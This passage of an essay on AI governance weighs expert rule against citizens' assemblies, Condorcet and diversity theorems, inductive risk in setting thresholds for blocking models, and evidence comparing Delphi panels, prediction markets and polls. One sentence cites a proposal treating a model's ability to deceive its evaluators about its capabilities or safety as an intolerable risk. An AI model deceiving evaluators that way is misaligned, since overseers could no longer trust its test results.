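*Authority and Expertise* raises another objection to expert rule, that citizens may find it no easier to identify the right expert than to judge the issue themselves. If so, obeying experts gains them nothing. Someone who cannot tell whether a laboratory's safety test is any good will struggle to choose between two professors who disagree about it. A record of scored forecasts is easier to judge than a professorship, because anyone can check whose probabilities came closer to what happened. But such a record does not help with value judgements, such as how many deaths would justify delaying a useful model.

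Estlund's argument is about who may rule, so a minister can accept it and still consult the most accurate method available. A Delphi panel that sends a minister an estimate of cyber risk gains no authority over anyone. Futarchy is more vulnerable to the argument, because a market price would itself turn a proposal into law. Hanson could reply that elected representatives would have chosen the welfare measure and adopted the system, but citizens would still have to accept that speculators are good judges of what raises welfare.

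### The Condorcet jury theorem

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, thinks Estlund concedes too much to the experts. She argues that inclusive deliberation combined with majority rule is more accurate than any form of rule by the few. In *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness* (2012), she argues that "more is smarter", other things being equal and under reasonable assumptions. Where a group can't include everyone, she favours choosing members at random. If she is right, a government that holds a citizens' assembly loses little or no accuracy.

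Much of the mathematical support for such claims goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each person has the same chance of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent. A majority is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and its accuracy rises towards certainty as the group grows. If three people are each right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. With 101 such people, the figure is about 98 per cent.

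By the same arithmetic, if each person is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote among 101 people is right about 2 per cent of the time. Estlund thinks people could easily be wrong more often than right, because their mistakes are often systematic. In a society full of racial prejudice, for example, voters may do worse than chance on questions involving race. He also overstates how much very slight competence helps. He describes a majority vote among 1,000 people who are each right 51 per cent of the time as almost certain to be correct, but the probability is about 73 per cent. It takes roughly 10,000 such people to reach 98 per cent.

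Independence is the least realistic of the assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot is not enough to secure it, since voters who never influence one another may still rely on the same evidence. Suppose all 101 members of an assembly read the same briefing about an AI model. The briefing is sound three times in four, and each member then has a 70 per cent chance of being right. When it is misleading, that chance falls to 30 per cent. Each member is right 60 per cent of the time overall, but the members tend to be wrong together.

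| Group size | Majority correct: independent, each right 60% of the time | Majority correct: independent, each right 40% of the time | Majority correct: one shared briefing, each right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 75% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 75% |

When members of a large assembly all rely on the same briefing, whether the majority is right depends almost entirely on whether the briefing is sound. A better briefing would improve the assembly's accuracy, but more members would not, so accuracy depends heavily on the organisers. Experts have the same problem if they all rely on the same few safety tests, so shared error is not in itself a reason to prefer a Delphi panel.

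Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) repaired the theorem by allowing for such common influences. Under their weaker assumptions, large crowds are fallible but still do better than small groups. This requires, roughly, that misleading circumstances be rarer than helpful ones, which is plausible for familiar questions but less so for a technology that often surprises its own developers. The result also compares larger and smaller groups of similar people, so it is no reason to think that 100 members of the public would beat nine specialists who are each much more likely to be right.

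### Diversity and ability

Landemore's argument also relies on a theorem about diversity. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page reported that a randomly chosen team could beat a team of the best individual performers. They argued that the best performers tend to think alike and so get stuck in the same places.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example of how this works. The version here uses four draft rules on releasing AI models, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. Each adviser who receives a draft either replaces it with a better one or leaves it alone.

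| Starting draft | Value | Adviser 1 gives back | Adviser 2 gives back | Adviser 3 gives back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | B | A | B |
| B | 50 | B | C | B |
| C | 75 | D | C | C |
| D | 100 | D | D | D |

Adviser 1 averages 75 points across the four starting points, and the others average about 69 each. But a team of copies of Adviser 1 that starts at A gets to B and then stops. If all three advisers work together, Adviser 1 improves A to B, Adviser 2 improves B to C, and Adviser 1 then improves C to the best draft. The mixed team reaches the best draft from any starting point.

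Thompson, a mathematician, objects in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that Hong and Page's theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. Hong and Page assume that every problem solver sometimes fails, and that at least one member of the group can improve on any answer that isn't the best. Thompson adds that the second assumption also requires that no two answers be equally good, a condition they left out. With that condition, the full set of solvers must always succeed and any one of them must sometimes fail.

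The defeated "best" team is also odd because it consists of copies of a single solver. Thompson imagines six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly include every face, so the resulting team contains every solver. Ten thousand throws will produce well over fifty copies of the best solver, and fifty of those copies form the theorem's "best" team. No government recruits advisers this way. Thompson remarks that ten copies of one algorithm would all paint the same wall of a house, whereas ten human painters would probably divide the work.

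Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which ten random solvers from a pool of 6,840 beat the ten best at finding the highest of 2,000 values. Thompson reproduced the result, then assembled the most diverse teams possible by Hong and Page's own measure. These teams did worse than the median of 200 random teams. If diversity had caused the random team's success, the most diverse teams should have done better. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a later replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that models like these can't reliably show when.

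The theorem fits political decisions badly in other ways. Romaniega points out that it requires all problem solvers to rank the possible answers identically. In an assembly on AI, one member may think a stricter draft is better because it prevents attacks, while another thinks it is worse because it slows work on defences. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* shows that the theorem also cannot apply to a yes-or-no vote. With only two options, a solver who sometimes fails must do so by staying with the wrong one. If every solver sometimes fails, nobody can improve on the wrong option, but the theorem assumes that somebody always can. Condorcet's original theorem covers only two options, so the two theorems cannot both support the same vote.

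A more modest argument for inclusion still holds, which is that people with different experience notice different things. A nurse may see a risk in a hospital AI system that its designer missed. But experts could listen to the nurse and then vote among themselves, as Estlund says of Aristotle's similar argument for larger groups. Benson (2021), in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy*, concludes that diversity alone cannot show that democratic deliberation beats every undemocratic alternative. Researchers have to test directly how well ordinary people judge AI, including how well they forecast its progress.

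### Deferring to an assembly

Estlund's question also applies to citizens' assemblies. Cristina Lafont, a philosopher who supports deliberative democracy, argues that an assembly with the power to decide would ask everyone else for "blind deference". Its members may resemble the public when they arrive, but after several weekends of briefings, reasons that most people have never considered may lead them to views that most of the public rejects. A citizen who opposes strict limits on AI models might learn that people much like her came to favour such limits, but she would not know whether she would have changed her mind too. Elected politicians also make decisions that many people oppose, but unlike assembly members, who are drawn by lot, they can be voted out.

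One reply is that people can't study every issue and already rely on others' judgement all the time. Mark Warren and John Gastil think an assembly can be a useful shortcut for citizens who lack the time to follow a complicated debate. This is a good reason to trust an assembly's advice, but a weaker reason to let its decisions bind people who have studied the issue and disagree.

Most supporters of assemblies therefore want them to advise, and Lafont accepts several advisory uses. An assembly might, for example, show how opinion could change with more information or draw attention to a problem that politicians have ignored. Parliament can then amend or reject the assembly's proposals, and voters can hold parliament responsible. But Hubertus Buchstein, who would let some assemblies make binding decisions, warns that members may lose motivation if they see that their work has no consequences.

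France's Citizens' Convention on Climate ran into this difficulty. As Ter-Minassian recounts, 150 people chosen by lot met for seven sessions and produced 149 proposals. The president had promised to put these "without a filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into effect. Most were changed or dropped, and a 2021 law weakened several of the most important. On Lafont's view, elected politicians were entitled to change the proposals, and the mistake was to promise the members otherwise.

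A referendum gives the final decision to all voters. British Columbia put its assembly's proposal for a new voting system to a popular vote, and Ireland did the same with its assemblies' proposals on same-sex marriage and abortion. A referendum meets Lafont's objection if voters consider the assembly's reasons, but less well if they simply follow its recommendation. Referendums are also slow. Voters could sensibly decide whether a government should have the power to block dangerous AI models, but a referendum on the exact test score that triggers a block might be out of date by the time the votes were counted.

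## The case for dividing the work between experts and citizens

A government could also split the decision, asking experts and forecasters what is likely to happen under each option, and citizens what is worth having and how much risk to bear. For a rule on releasing AI models, a Delphi panel or prediction market might estimate the damage that criminals could do with a given model, while a citizens' assembly decided how much expected damage should stop its release. Futarchy divides the work this way, with speculators in place of experts. Accuracy would then be the standard for the forecasts, since events may eventually show who was right, while acceptance would matter most for the value judgments, which events can't settle. The split also fits public preferences, since people often want experts to design policy.

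### Citizens choose the aims

The philosopher Thomas Christiano (2019) has turned the idea into a theory of citizenship. Citizens choose society's aims, including the trade-offs between them, and the rest of the state works out how to achieve them. Everyone has an equal say, and the choices must be definite enough to guide policy. "AI should be safe" would not be enough, since nobody disagrees with it. For instance, citizens would have to say how long they would delay a useful medical model to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of a major attack. They could not choose aims that conflict with the values behind democracy, which for Christiano include basic liberal rights.

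Christiano points out that people rely on doctors and mechanics whose reasoning they can't explain, and still get what they want. Citizens can likewise leave the means of policy to experts without losing control. The aims of policy are different, because society doesn't generally recognise experts on them. Christiano grants that some people think about values better than others, but citizens with very different outlooks have no uncontroversial way to identify those people.

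Christiano admits that choosing aims is not enough. Citizens also need some confidence that the government is pursuing those aims. This takes factual knowledge, which better-off people acquire more easily through their jobs. In *Christiano’s Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*, Ivanković (2015) describes part of Christiano's answer as a chain of people whose knowledge overlaps. An economist explains a policy to an analyst, who explains it to a politician or journalist, who explains it to everyone else. The results of a safety test could reach the public in the same way, though anyone in the chain might leave out a caveat.

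The United Nations divides its work on AI in a similar way. In 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel (2026) describes its mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Member states discuss policy in a separate dialogue that draws on the panel's findings (UN News, 2026). Governments make the value judgements there, so the arrangement separates facts from values without giving the public a direct say.

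### Four tasks for an assembly

*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) sorts the tasks a government might give a citizens’ assembly on AI into four types: articulating values, diagnosing a technical incident, choosing an emergency response, and reviewing institutions afterwards. The essay appeared in August 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site.

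Xiyue gives the assembly the task of deciding, well before any crisis, what society wants from AI and how much risk it will accept. This calls for slow reflection on common purposes, and there is no emergency to rush it. Xiyue leaves the investigation of attacks to specialists. If criminals use a newly released model to shut down a hospital's network, investigators must find out how the attack worked, perhaps within hours. An assembly would take too long and would usually lack the knowledge, and briefing its members on the details might help someone repeat the attack.

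Officials must then decide whether to switch the model off. They have to act fast, but a democracy should not give them unlimited power, so Xiyue would have an assembly set the limits of emergency action in advance. The assembly might let officials suspend a model for two weeks, but not read users' conversations without a court order. After the crisis, an assembly would review whether officials kept to those limits and to wider public norms. Citizens suit this task for much the same reasons as the first: there is time, and the public can set the standards.

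The review is harder to separate from the diagnosis than this scheme implies. Members judging whether officials were right to suspend the model will want to know how strong the evidence was at the time, and they will have to ask specialists, some of whom may have recommended the suspension.

Xiyue's main precedent, the French climate convention, also fits the scheme imperfectly. The government set a target of cutting emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030 and asked the members to find socially just ways to meet it. The citizens therefore worked mostly on means, although their choices determined who would bear the burden. Ter-Minassian reports that members sometimes felt that experts were steering them, especially when expert advice conflicted with their own priorities. The convention is better evidence that citizens can draft detailed policy than that they can keep to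 values while experts keep to facts.

The AI & Democracy Foundation's *AI is a complex, technical policy area. Shouldn't experts make the decisions?* (2026) recommends giving assemblies mainly normative or political questions. But it accepts that nobody can fully separate these from technical questions, because decisions about large AI systems also determine who benefits and who loses.

### How much evidence is enough

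Philosophers of science raise the more basic objection that experts cannot even state the facts without making value judgements. Richard Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand much more certainty before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The chance of such a mistake is called inductive risk, a term the philosopher Carl Hempel introduced in 1965.

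In an invented example, a regulator expects to see 200 AI models, of which 20 are dangerous and 180 harmless. A test gives each model a score from 0 to 100, and the regulator blocks every model that reaches a chosen threshold. Dangerous models tend to score higher, but the two groups' scores overlap. The last three columns show the weighted total of both kinds of error, counting each needless ban as 1 and each missed danger as 2, 5 or 100.

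| Threshold | Dangerous models released | Harmless models blocked | Cost if a missed danger counts as 2 | Cost if it counts as 5 | Cost if it counts as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 54 | 56 | 59 | **154** |
| 60 | 4 | 18 | 26 | **38** | 418 |
| 80 | 10 | 2 | **22** | 52 | 1,002 |

The two columns of errors are matters of fact, so experts could get them wrong, and better testing or later events could correct them. How much weight to give a missed danger is a value judgment, which can't be settled by testing. A threshold of 80 is best for anyone who thinks one missed danger is as bad as fewer than about 2.7 needless bans, 40 is best for anyone who puts that number above 12, and 60 is best for anyone in between.

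Facts can also change which threshold a person should prefer. Suppose forecasters conclude that only 4 of the 200 models are dangerous and that the test is as good as before. Someone who counts a missed danger as 5 should now prefer a threshold of 80 to one of 60, even though their values haven't changed.

The division works well so far, since experts can estimate the errors and citizens can choose how to weigh them. But the way experts arrive at their numbers poses a problem. Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extends Rudner's argument to choices that scientists make long before they report a conclusion. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that they had dosed for two years with dioxin, a pollutant. Pathologists re-examined the slides of the female rats' livers for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and others did so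 at the paper industry's request in 1990. Each evaluation produced a different tumour count. The seven pathologists in the 1990 group could not agree on how to classify some of the growths, so they took a majority vote.

A pathologist who counts every doubtful growth as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous and risks needless regulation, while counting none of them risks harm to public health. The 1990 count led Maine to relax its rules. Officials who saw only the totals could not have known how much those totals depended on the doubtful cases.

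People who grade AI tests face similar choices. If a model breaks into a simulated network but leaves before copying any files, one grader may record a success and another a failure. Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a stricter judge, who flags borderline responses, will find a higher rate of harm in the same model. Hiding each model's identity from the graders would help prevent favouritism, but their errors might still fall more heavily on some models than on others. In the dioxin study, pathologists could recognise the rats on higher doses by other damage to their livers.

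Douglas argues that values help determine how much doubt is tolerable. She does not think that wanting a result is ever a reason to believe it, and she gives values little role when there is almost no doubt or when a mistake would affect nobody outside the research.

In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey defended a version of this division, in which scientists report probabilities and let others decide what to accept. Rudner had already replied to this idea, arguing that anyone who says a probability is 20 per cent is accepting a hypothesis. That reply is weak, because an expert can believe that a chance is about 20 per cent without weighing what would follow from being wrong. Katie Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, agrees that Rudner's critics had a point but defends his conclusion, partly by considering the form in which advisers have to communicate.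 For example, a panellist may think that the chance of a serious attack is somewhere between 5 and 20 per cent. If the ministry's questionnaire offers only "low", "medium" and "high", she has to decide whether she would rather risk overstating the chance or understating it.

Forecasts scored by the Brier rule come closest to what Jeffrey wanted, because the rule gives forecasters no reason to skew them towards the error that would harm society less. But someone still has to define the event to forecast.

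### Who writes the question

Defining the event already involves value judgments. By treating 50 deaths or serious injuries as comparable to 1 billion dollars of damage, the California and New York laws imply a rate of 20 million dollars per person. Experts who estimate the chance of such a "catastrophe" adopt that rate whether or not they agree with it. The harm scale in a Delphi study of AI risks from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) raises the same problem. So does the table above, which treats all needless bans as equally harmful, although blocking a harmless chatbot does far less damage than blocking a tool that finds flaws in hospital networks.

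The wording of a choice can also influence what citizens say they value. Ivanković argues that Christiano's division overlooks people who know how to steer a choice through how they present it. An organiser could truthfully tell an assembly either that a threshold of 40 catches 19 of the 20 dangerous models or that 54 of the 73 models it blocks are harmless. Members who heard only one of these statements might well recommend a different threshold.

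Sometimes experts answer the value question themselves. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a model poses an intolerable risk if it can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its capabilities or safety. It expresses "high confidence" that models should not be permitted to cross this line, and lower confidence in a way of measuring it. Deciding what society should forbid is a value judgment rather than a technical finding, though the line may be sensible. Even the UN panel, which is not supposed to prescribe policy, defines a good job as one with fair pay, autonomy and a reliable path to social dignity. That definition is also a value judgment, though few people would object to it.

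### Working in rounds

Defenders of the division can accept that facts and values mix but still try to keep the value judgements in the open, for example by having citizens decide how much worse one kind of error is than another before the experts begin. Kaur shows how a regulator could turn that choice into a testing requirement. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as a needless delay, the regulator should release a model only when the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 to L. For L = 100, the highest acceptable probability is just under 1 per cent.

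Suppose an unsafe model would give a harmful response to one prompt in 100 and an acceptable model to half as many, and the regulator initially thinks the two equally likely. At L = 10, a model would have to get through 458 independent prompts without a harmful response. At L = 100, it would need to get through 915. If an unsafe model gave a harmful response to only one prompt in 10,000, and an acceptable model still to half as many, the number required at L = 100 would rise to 92,097. Citizens could therefore determine how much testing the experts had to do by choosing L, even if they understood none of the statistics.

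If the graders were given the same instruction and counted every doubtful result as dangerous, the panel then rounded its estimate up, and the regulator also picked a low threshold, the assembly's preference would be counted three times. MacGillivray (2019) argues that value judgements should be made in a structured decision analysis, not informally during the risk assessment. On that approach, graders would report doubtful results separately, and the regulator would apply the assembly's weight once, at the end.

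Experts can also publish their results under several sets of values, as in the last three columns of the table. This shows where a disagreement about values affects the decision. If one member of an assembly thinks a missed danger is as bad as 4 needless bans and another thinks it is as bad as 10, they can both support a threshold of 60.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of policy paths*, recommend something similar for large scientific assessments such as those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They reject the simple division of labour in which politicians choose the goals and researchers find the means, because nobody can judge a goal without knowing what pursuing it will do. For example, a government might aim to limit global warming to 2°C by burning a lot of plant-based fuel instead of coal and oil. Growing the fuel could take over farmland and raise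 food prices, and clearing land for it could even increase emissions. People who learned this might want different means or a different goal.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch would therefore have researchers map several policies, each with its goals, means and side effects, for the public to debate. After the government had acted, researchers would study the effects again. The Potsdam Institute's *A policy advice model for the IPCC assessments* describes this as a continuous feedback loop between society, science and politics. But no assessment can cover every policy, so whoever picks the few it covers has a great deal of power. Edenhofer and Kowarsch would involve politicians and affected groups in the selection, but they admit that researchers do not yet know how best to do this in global assessments with huge numbers of stakeholders.

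An assembly on AI could work the same way. It might begin by deciding that one missed danger is as bad as 100 needless bans. The experts would report that this weight implies a threshold of 40, which would block 54 harmless models, including some that hospitals want for defence. Members could then lower the weight or ask for an exemption for hospitals, and the experts would estimate the effects of the new rule. Each round takes time and gives the experts another chance to influence the decision. Because new models appear every few months, an assembly would do better to set weights for classes of models than to consider models one at a time.

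Citizens also could not rule on every doubtful test result, but experts can check which ones affect the decision. Suppose graders disagree about a model that scored 55 and is listed as harmless in the table. If it is really dangerous, a threshold of 60 misses five dangerous models instead of four, while a threshold of 40 needlessly blocks 53 models instead of 54. If the assembly considers a missed danger as bad as 5 needless blocks, the best threshold is 60 either way, and the graders can settle the matter among themselves. If it considers a missed danger as bad as 11 needless blocks, reclassifying the model as dangerous moves the best threshold from 60 to 40, so the experts should tell the assembly about the disagreement.

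## How far the methods differ in accuracy and in how participants rate them

Choosing between accuracy and acceptance is only difficult if the methods people prefer are much less accurate than the best one. In an experiment published in 2011, Graefe and Armstrong had groups answer the same questions using different methods and then rate the experience. They found no clear difference in accuracy, but participants liked some methods much better than others. Larger studies comparing prediction markets with polls and professional forecasts have also usually found modest differences in accuracy. Very few researchers have measured the accuracy of citizens' assemblies.

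### An experiment on accuracy and satisfaction

Graefe and Armstrong randomly assigned 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania to 44 groups, 11 for each of four methods. Most groups had four to six members. In a one-hour session, each group estimated ten percentages that the researchers could look up. For example, the students were told that 4.1 per cent of the US population was aged 65 or over in 1900 and had to estimate the share in 2000.

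Some groups held an ordinary face-to-face meeting and tried to agree on each answer. In nominal groups, members wrote down their own estimates, discussed them around a table and then wrote down final estimates alone. Delphi group members worked at separate computers for two rounds, and after the first, the software showed them everyone's estimates, ranges and comments. The researchers took the median of the final estimates for both nominal and Delphi groups. In the prediction markets, students used play money to trade contracts whose final value would be the correct percentage, and the last price counted as the group's answer. An automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell, made up for the small number of traders.

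| Method | Average error (percentage points) | Improvement on a simple average of members' first estimates | Rank for confidence in the group's answers | Rank for satisfaction with the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 0.54 | 1 | 3 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 | 0.41 | 2 | 1 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 | 0.17 | 3 | 4 |
| Face-to-face meetings | 7.21 | Not measured | 4 | 2 |

The overall differences in accuracy were not statistically significant and could easily have arisen by chance. With only 11 groups for each method, the researchers might have missed a real but modest difference. Still, Delphi's lead over the meetings looks fragile because it depends entirely on two questions, about overweight children and households with computers. Without them, the meetings would have been slightly more accurate. Delphi's average error was lower than that of the meetings on five questions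 and higher on the other five. Nominal groups had a lower average error than Delphi on six of the ten questions. Markets were significantly less accurate than meetings on three questions and significantly more accurate on none.

This would have surprised the eight specialists, including Robin Hanson, who sent in predictions beforehand. Collectively, they ranked Delphi first and markets second, and none expected meetings to beat any other method.

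Most of the gain in accuracy came from pooling estimates. The Delphi groups' final answers were on average 3.6 points closer to the truth than their members' first estimates. Averaging those first estimates would have achieved about 3.1 points of that gain, so the comments and the second round added only about half a point. Even so, Delphi was the only method whose improvement on a simple average was statistically significant. A government can get a simple average from a one-round expert survey, which is quicker to run than a Delphi process.

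### What participants thought of the methods

After the session, the students rated their group and its process on a seven-point scale. Nominal groups received the best ratings on seven of eight attributes, including satisfaction, effectiveness and cooperation, and meetings usually came second. Traders gave their markets the worst ratings on six attributes and the second worst on the other two. They also found markets by far the hardest method to take part in.

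The best-liked method, nominal groups, was therefore almost as accurate as the most accurate one, Delphi, with an average error only 0.3 points higher. Ordinary meetings, which ranked second for satisfaction, had an average error about 1.6 points higher than Delphi's, though that gap may also be due to chance.

Confidence was a better guide to accuracy than satisfaction was. The four methods ranked in the same order for members' confidence in their group's answers as for accuracy, with Delphi first and meetings last, although two random orderings of four methods would match one time in 24. Graefe and Armstrong suspect that people in meetings realised their group had not drawn on everything its members knew. Delphi members also reported the most disagreement. The researchers think revealing disagreement can be useful because it warns decision-makers that the answer is uncertain.

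The poor ratings for markets may partly reflect the rules of this experiment. Traders competed with members of their own group for prizes of $4 to $6, which probably did not help them feel cooperative. In the other methods, groups competed with one another and members shared any winnings. Traders also had no way to explain their trades, and Graefe and Armstrong suggest that adding a chat room or forum might help.

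Earlier experiments that they review also found that people like nominal groups. Van de Ven and Delbecq, who had developed the technique, reported in 1974 that participants in nominal groups were the most satisfied, and that satisfaction differed little between Delphi and meetings. Boje and Murnighan, who had no such stake in the method, found in 1982 that participants preferred nominal groups and rated Delphi only slightly above working alone.

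Disliking a method can also lead people to misuse its results. In Graefe's 2009 dissertation, *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, participants could depart from their group's answer in a final estimate of their own. They departed from market results more often than from the results of the other methods, and doing so made their estimates less accurate. A minister who overrides a market's forecast because markets seem strange could make the same mistake. A slightly less accurate method that the minister trusts might then lead to a better decision.

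### From almanac questions to policy

The ranking could change for policy questions, because panellists may each know different things. The students all knew roughly the same things about the factual questions they were answering, so they had little to learn from one another. On the likely damage from AI-assisted attacks, one panellist may know how criminals choose their targets while another knows how hospitals back up their records. Graefe and Armstrong expect structured methods such as Delphi to have a much larger advantage when each member has information that is new to the others.

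They also expect meetings to do worse in organisations with a hierarchy, where junior staff may hesitate to contradict a superior. The students had no superior in the room. Markets made up of five students who have just watched a tutorial are also a poor test of what thousands of experienced traders could do. Satisfaction might also change with the topic, because students estimating the population of Australia have little reason to quarrel, while a panel on AI rules might include both a developer and someone who wants to ban its product.

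Graefe's dissertation also includes a field experiment on long-term forecasting, in which markets performed as well as Delphi. That conclusion appears to be based on how closely the two sets of results agreed. If so, the experiment shows that a market can reproduce a Delphi panel's views, but not that either method was accurate.

### Delphi's record in other experiments

A broader review, Rowe and Wright's *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), found stronger evidence for Delphi. It counted how often each method had been more accurate in earlier experiments. Compared with "statistical groups", which work much like an expert survey, Delphi was more accurate in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, it was more accurate in five and less accurate in one, again with two ties. The review found no consistent evidence that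 Delphi was more accurate than other structured methods.

Graefe and Armstrong rechecked the comparison with discussion groups and excluded two papers that had not measured accuracy on numerical estimates, which reduced Delphi's lead to three studies to one. This is weak evidence, because if the two methods were equally accurate, Delphi would still win at least three of four decided studies 31 per cent of the time. It would win at least twelve of fourteen, its record against one-round surveys, less than 1 per cent of the time. The case for preferring Delphi is therefore much stronger against a one-round survey than against a meeting. But a count of studies does not measure the size of the advantage, which was only about half a point in Graefe and Armstrong's experiment.

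There is little evidence that Delphi is more accurate than nominal groups, which participants liked better. Of three earlier experiments that compared the two on numerical estimates, one found nominal groups more accurate and the other two found no difference.

Rowe and Wright warn against generalising from any of these experiments, because the typical laboratory version of Delphi differs from the original in important ways. For example, panellists may have less expertise or receive a different kind of feedback. Rowe and Wright suggest that a Delphi panel run to ideal specifications might well do better, but there are few good tests of this. The *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published with their review, notes that few studies have tried to validate the method.

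### Prediction markets and forecasting polls

Prediction markets have had a much larger test. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that included Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, took part in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. The finding that prediction polls can beat a market comes from one of the project's experiments, described in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017). The researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade in a market or to answer polls, alone or in teams, and participants forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons.

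Which method was more accurate depended on how the researchers combined the stated probabilities. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average. But when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then adjusted the result to correct for excessive caution, the team polls were more accurate than the market, especially in the early stages of long-running questions. Atanasov's Scientific American article, *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, puts the reduction in error at 10 to 20 per cent. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the project had moved superforecasters to a separate group, so they do not explain the result.

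*Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) reports a later experiment that obtained prices and probabilities from the same people. Before placing each order, the 535 traders had to state how likely they thought the event was. The researchers combined these stated beliefs in increasingly elaborate ways and compared the results with market prices on 113 questions. They used a Brier scale from 0 to 2, so the table halves their scores to fit the 0-to-1 scale explained earlier.

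| Source of the forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Simple average of all stated beliefs | 0.142 |
| Most recent 20 per cent of beliefs only | 0.125 |
| The same, with more weight for accurate forecasters | 0.109 |
| The same, with the result moved towards 0 or 1 | 0.105 |
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Average of the market price and the best combination of beliefs | 0.105 |

The best combination of beliefs scored slightly better than the market, but the difference was not statistically significant. It was like giving the correct answer a probability of 67.6 per cent instead of 66.3 per cent. The difference between the best and worst ways of combining the same beliefs was more than four times as large. An official running a survey may therefore improve accuracy more by pooling the answers carefully than by replacing the survey with a market.

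The final adjustment turns a pooled probability p into p² / (p² + (1 − p)²), so 70 per cent becomes about 84 per cent. One reason for adjusting is that people often have different evidence, so if several of them independently find good reasons to expect an attack, together they have more reason to expect it than any of them has alone. However, the adjustment would make a forecast worse if everyone had relied on the same misleading report.

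Weighting people by their records is harder to reconcile with giving everyone an equal say. Dana and colleagues gave each forecaster a weight from 0.1 for the worst record to 1 for the best, then raised it to the fourth power, so the best forecaster could count 10,000 times as much as the worst. Influence was also unequal in the market, where the ten most active traders accounted for 44 per cent of the shares ordered. Citizens might accept such inequality in a forecast of cyberattacks but object to it in a decision about how much risk to bear.

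A newly appointed panel would have no track records for weighting its members. Atanasov writes that about twenty scored questions per forecaster were enough to identify skill, but collecting them takes time. Self-rated expertise is no substitute, because people who considered themselves experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate than people who made more modest claims.

During the first half of the time a question was open, the best combination of beliefs was more accurate than market prices, scoring 0.116 against 0.136. In the second half, prices were marginally better, at 0.093 against 0.096. Governments usually need forecasts early, while they can still change course, which favours polls. But the traders had seen the market's prices before they stated their beliefs, so the experiment can't show how accurate those beliefs would have been without a market.

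Neither experiment shows how a large market with real money would perform. The 535 traders competed for a place on a leaderboard and a chance to join the superforecasters, and they received $250 gift cards regardless of their accuracy. Atanasov acknowledges that the market might do better with thousands of traders and strong financial incentives.

### Real-money markets and professional forecasters

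Kalshi, a regulated American exchange where people bet real money, provides evidence of that kind. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, compares Kalshi's prices since 2022 with the Bloomberg consensus, which is based on a survey of forecasters shortly before official figures come out. Kalshi's prices imply a probability for each possible figure, from which the researchers calculated a mean and a median forecast. The table gives average errors in percentage points on the day of release.

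| Figure | Bloomberg consensus | Kalshi mean | Kalshi median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall consumer price inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 |
| Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 |

For overall inflation, the average error of Kalshi's median forecast was 22 per cent lower than that of the Bloomberg consensus. The difference was less than 0.02 percentage points and was significant only at the 10 per cent level, meaning that a result this strong would occur about one time in ten if the two were equally accurate. Diercks and colleagues made 18 comparisons with Bloomberg across these three figures, using different summaries of the prices and different measures of error. Three favoured Kalshi at the 10 per cent significance level and none significantly favoured Bloomberg. Chance alone would produce about two significant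 results, counting both directions.

Fortune (2026) reports that a study by Kalshi found that its average error in forecasting inflation was 40.1 per cent lower than that of consensus forecasts between February 2023 and mid-2025. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the Federal Reserve paper gives a more cautious estimate.

On the day of each Federal Reserve interest rate decision, the outcome that Kalshi's traders thought most likely always occurred. Their forecasts were significantly better than those implied by the older futures market, but the difference came from a single meeting in September 2024. About 150 days ahead, Kalshi's errors were very similar to those of the professionals the Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys.

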